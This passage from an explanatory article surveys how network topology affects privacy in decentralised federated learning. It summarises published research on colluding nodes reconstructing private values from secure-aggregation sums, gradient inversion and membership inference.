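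They make a similar point about differential privacy, which limits what anyone can infer about individual records by adding calibrated noise. With secure aggregation, the noise from all contributors adds up, so each node can add less when more nodes contribute. Nodes in sparse networks must add more noise for the same protection, which lowers accuracy.

Even if each sum is perfectly secure, nodes that combine several sums can work out the private values. Suppose three nodes hold private values a, b and c, and three colluding neighbours learn that a + b = 7, a + c = 13 and b + c = 8. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives 2a = 12, so a = 6, b = 1 and c = 7.

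In *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning*, Dekker, Erkin and Conti (2023) measured how often curious nodes can recover their neighbours' private values from sums. In randomly generated groups of 18 nodes, three curious nodes observed sums over their 15 neighbours. They could recover the exact private value of at least one neighbour in 11.0% of the groups. Where recovery was possible, it took an average of 8.8 sums per curious node, because the private values kept changing between sums. The size of the wider network does not affect whether a given group is vulnerable.

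The 11.0% figure excludes cases in which a curious node has only one honest neighbour, because the node could then find that neighbour's value by subtraction. The figure is also an average over random patterns of links, so it does not give the risk for a particular network.

Exact recovery depends on neighbourhoods that overlap to form cycles. Dekker and colleagues prove that k colluding nodes cannot recover any value from the sums if the network's shortest cycle has more than 2k links. The 16-node ring has a single cycle of 16 links, so up to seven colluding nodes cannot recover any value this way, provided no two of them are adjacent. If two are adjacent, each has at most one honest neighbour, and subtracting the colluders' own values from the sum may be enough to reveal that neighbour's value.

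The fully connected network has cycles of three links, so the proof covers only one curious node. The network is still safe from this attack if at least two nodes are honest and no node drops out. Every curious node's sum then covers the same honest nodes, so comparing the sums cannot isolate one of them. The risk arises between these extremes, where neighbourhoods overlap but are not identical.

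Operators could remove links to break short cycles, but this slowed averaging considerably in Dekker and colleagues' simulations with 50 nodes. Letting nodes change neighbours can help to mix models, but it can also weaken privacy, because a curious node that collects sums from two different sets of neighbours learns as much as two colluding nodes with fixed neighbours.

Pasquini and colleagues describe an attack in which two colluding nodes have the same neighbours except for one target, so they can recover the target's model by subtracting one sum of their neighbours' models from the other. Even in a fully connected network, they can create this difference if one of them pretends that the target has dropped out and the aggregation method accepts a sum without it.

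Yu and colleagues studied a harder case, in which curious nodes know neither the individual models nor the weights in each sum. The weights are fractions, so multiplying them by a common denominator turns them into small whole numbers. Their attack uses methods from cryptography to search for whole-number weights that could have produced the observed sums, then solves for the models.

On networks of ten nodes and 20 links, six curious nodes found all the correct sets of weights in 98% of trials, but their list of candidates contained about 1,500 sets on average. Eight curious nodes always found all the correct sets, in a list of about 18. Knowing which neighbours contributed to each sum narrowed the choice further. Even some wrong candidates led to recognisable images.

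The attack needs at least as many curious nodes as honest ones in the part of the network it targets, which is a demanding condition. The curious nodes must also see different combinations of models. In a fully connected network with equal weights, they all see the same combination, so adding more curious nodes does not help the attack.

### Why the spread of links matters

Two networks with the same density can protect data differently. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound for Decentralized Federated Learning*, study methods that give every node the exact average of all gradients. They prove that colluding curious nodes can always learn the sum of the gradients in each connected group of honest nodes that remains when the curious nodes are removed. Cryptography cannot prevent this without making the average less accurate.

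A larger group hides each member better. If the private values are independent and follow the same bell curve, the sum of a group of m nodes reveals the following amount about one member's value:

**information revealed = ½ · log₂(m/(m − 1)) bits**

For large groups, this is roughly proportional to 1/m. In a group of one, the sum is the node's own value, so the attacker learns it exactly.

If one of 16 fully connected nodes is curious, the other 15 form one group, and their sum reveals roughly 0.05 bits about each value. The result is the same on a ring, because the other nodes remain connected in a line. On a star, a curious outer node also learns roughly 0.05 bits about each value, but a curious hub learns every value exactly because the other nodes are connected only through it.

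With more curious nodes, density makes a clearer difference. Two curious nodes on opposite sides of the ring split the honest nodes into two groups of seven, which raises the leakage to about 0.11 bits per value, while it stays at about 0.05 in the fully connected network. If every second node on the ring is curious, each honest node is alone and fully exposed, but eight curious nodes in the fully connected network learn about 0.10 bits per value. These figures are the minimum that any exact method reveals. Plain decentralised SGD reveals more because neighbours see whole models.

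Li and colleagues applied gradient inversion to the summed gradients of groups of honest nodes in a 50-node network, where each node computed its gradient on one image. The reconstructed images became less accurate as the groups grew from one node to 16.

The researchers then compared two kinds of network with ten nodes and 15 links, trained on CIFAR-10. In one, most nodes had close to the average of three neighbours, while the other was scale-free. They assigned the curious nodes to the best-connected positions first. Membership inference succeeded more often in the scale-free networks, where losing a few hubs to curious nodes leaves the honest nodes in smaller groups.
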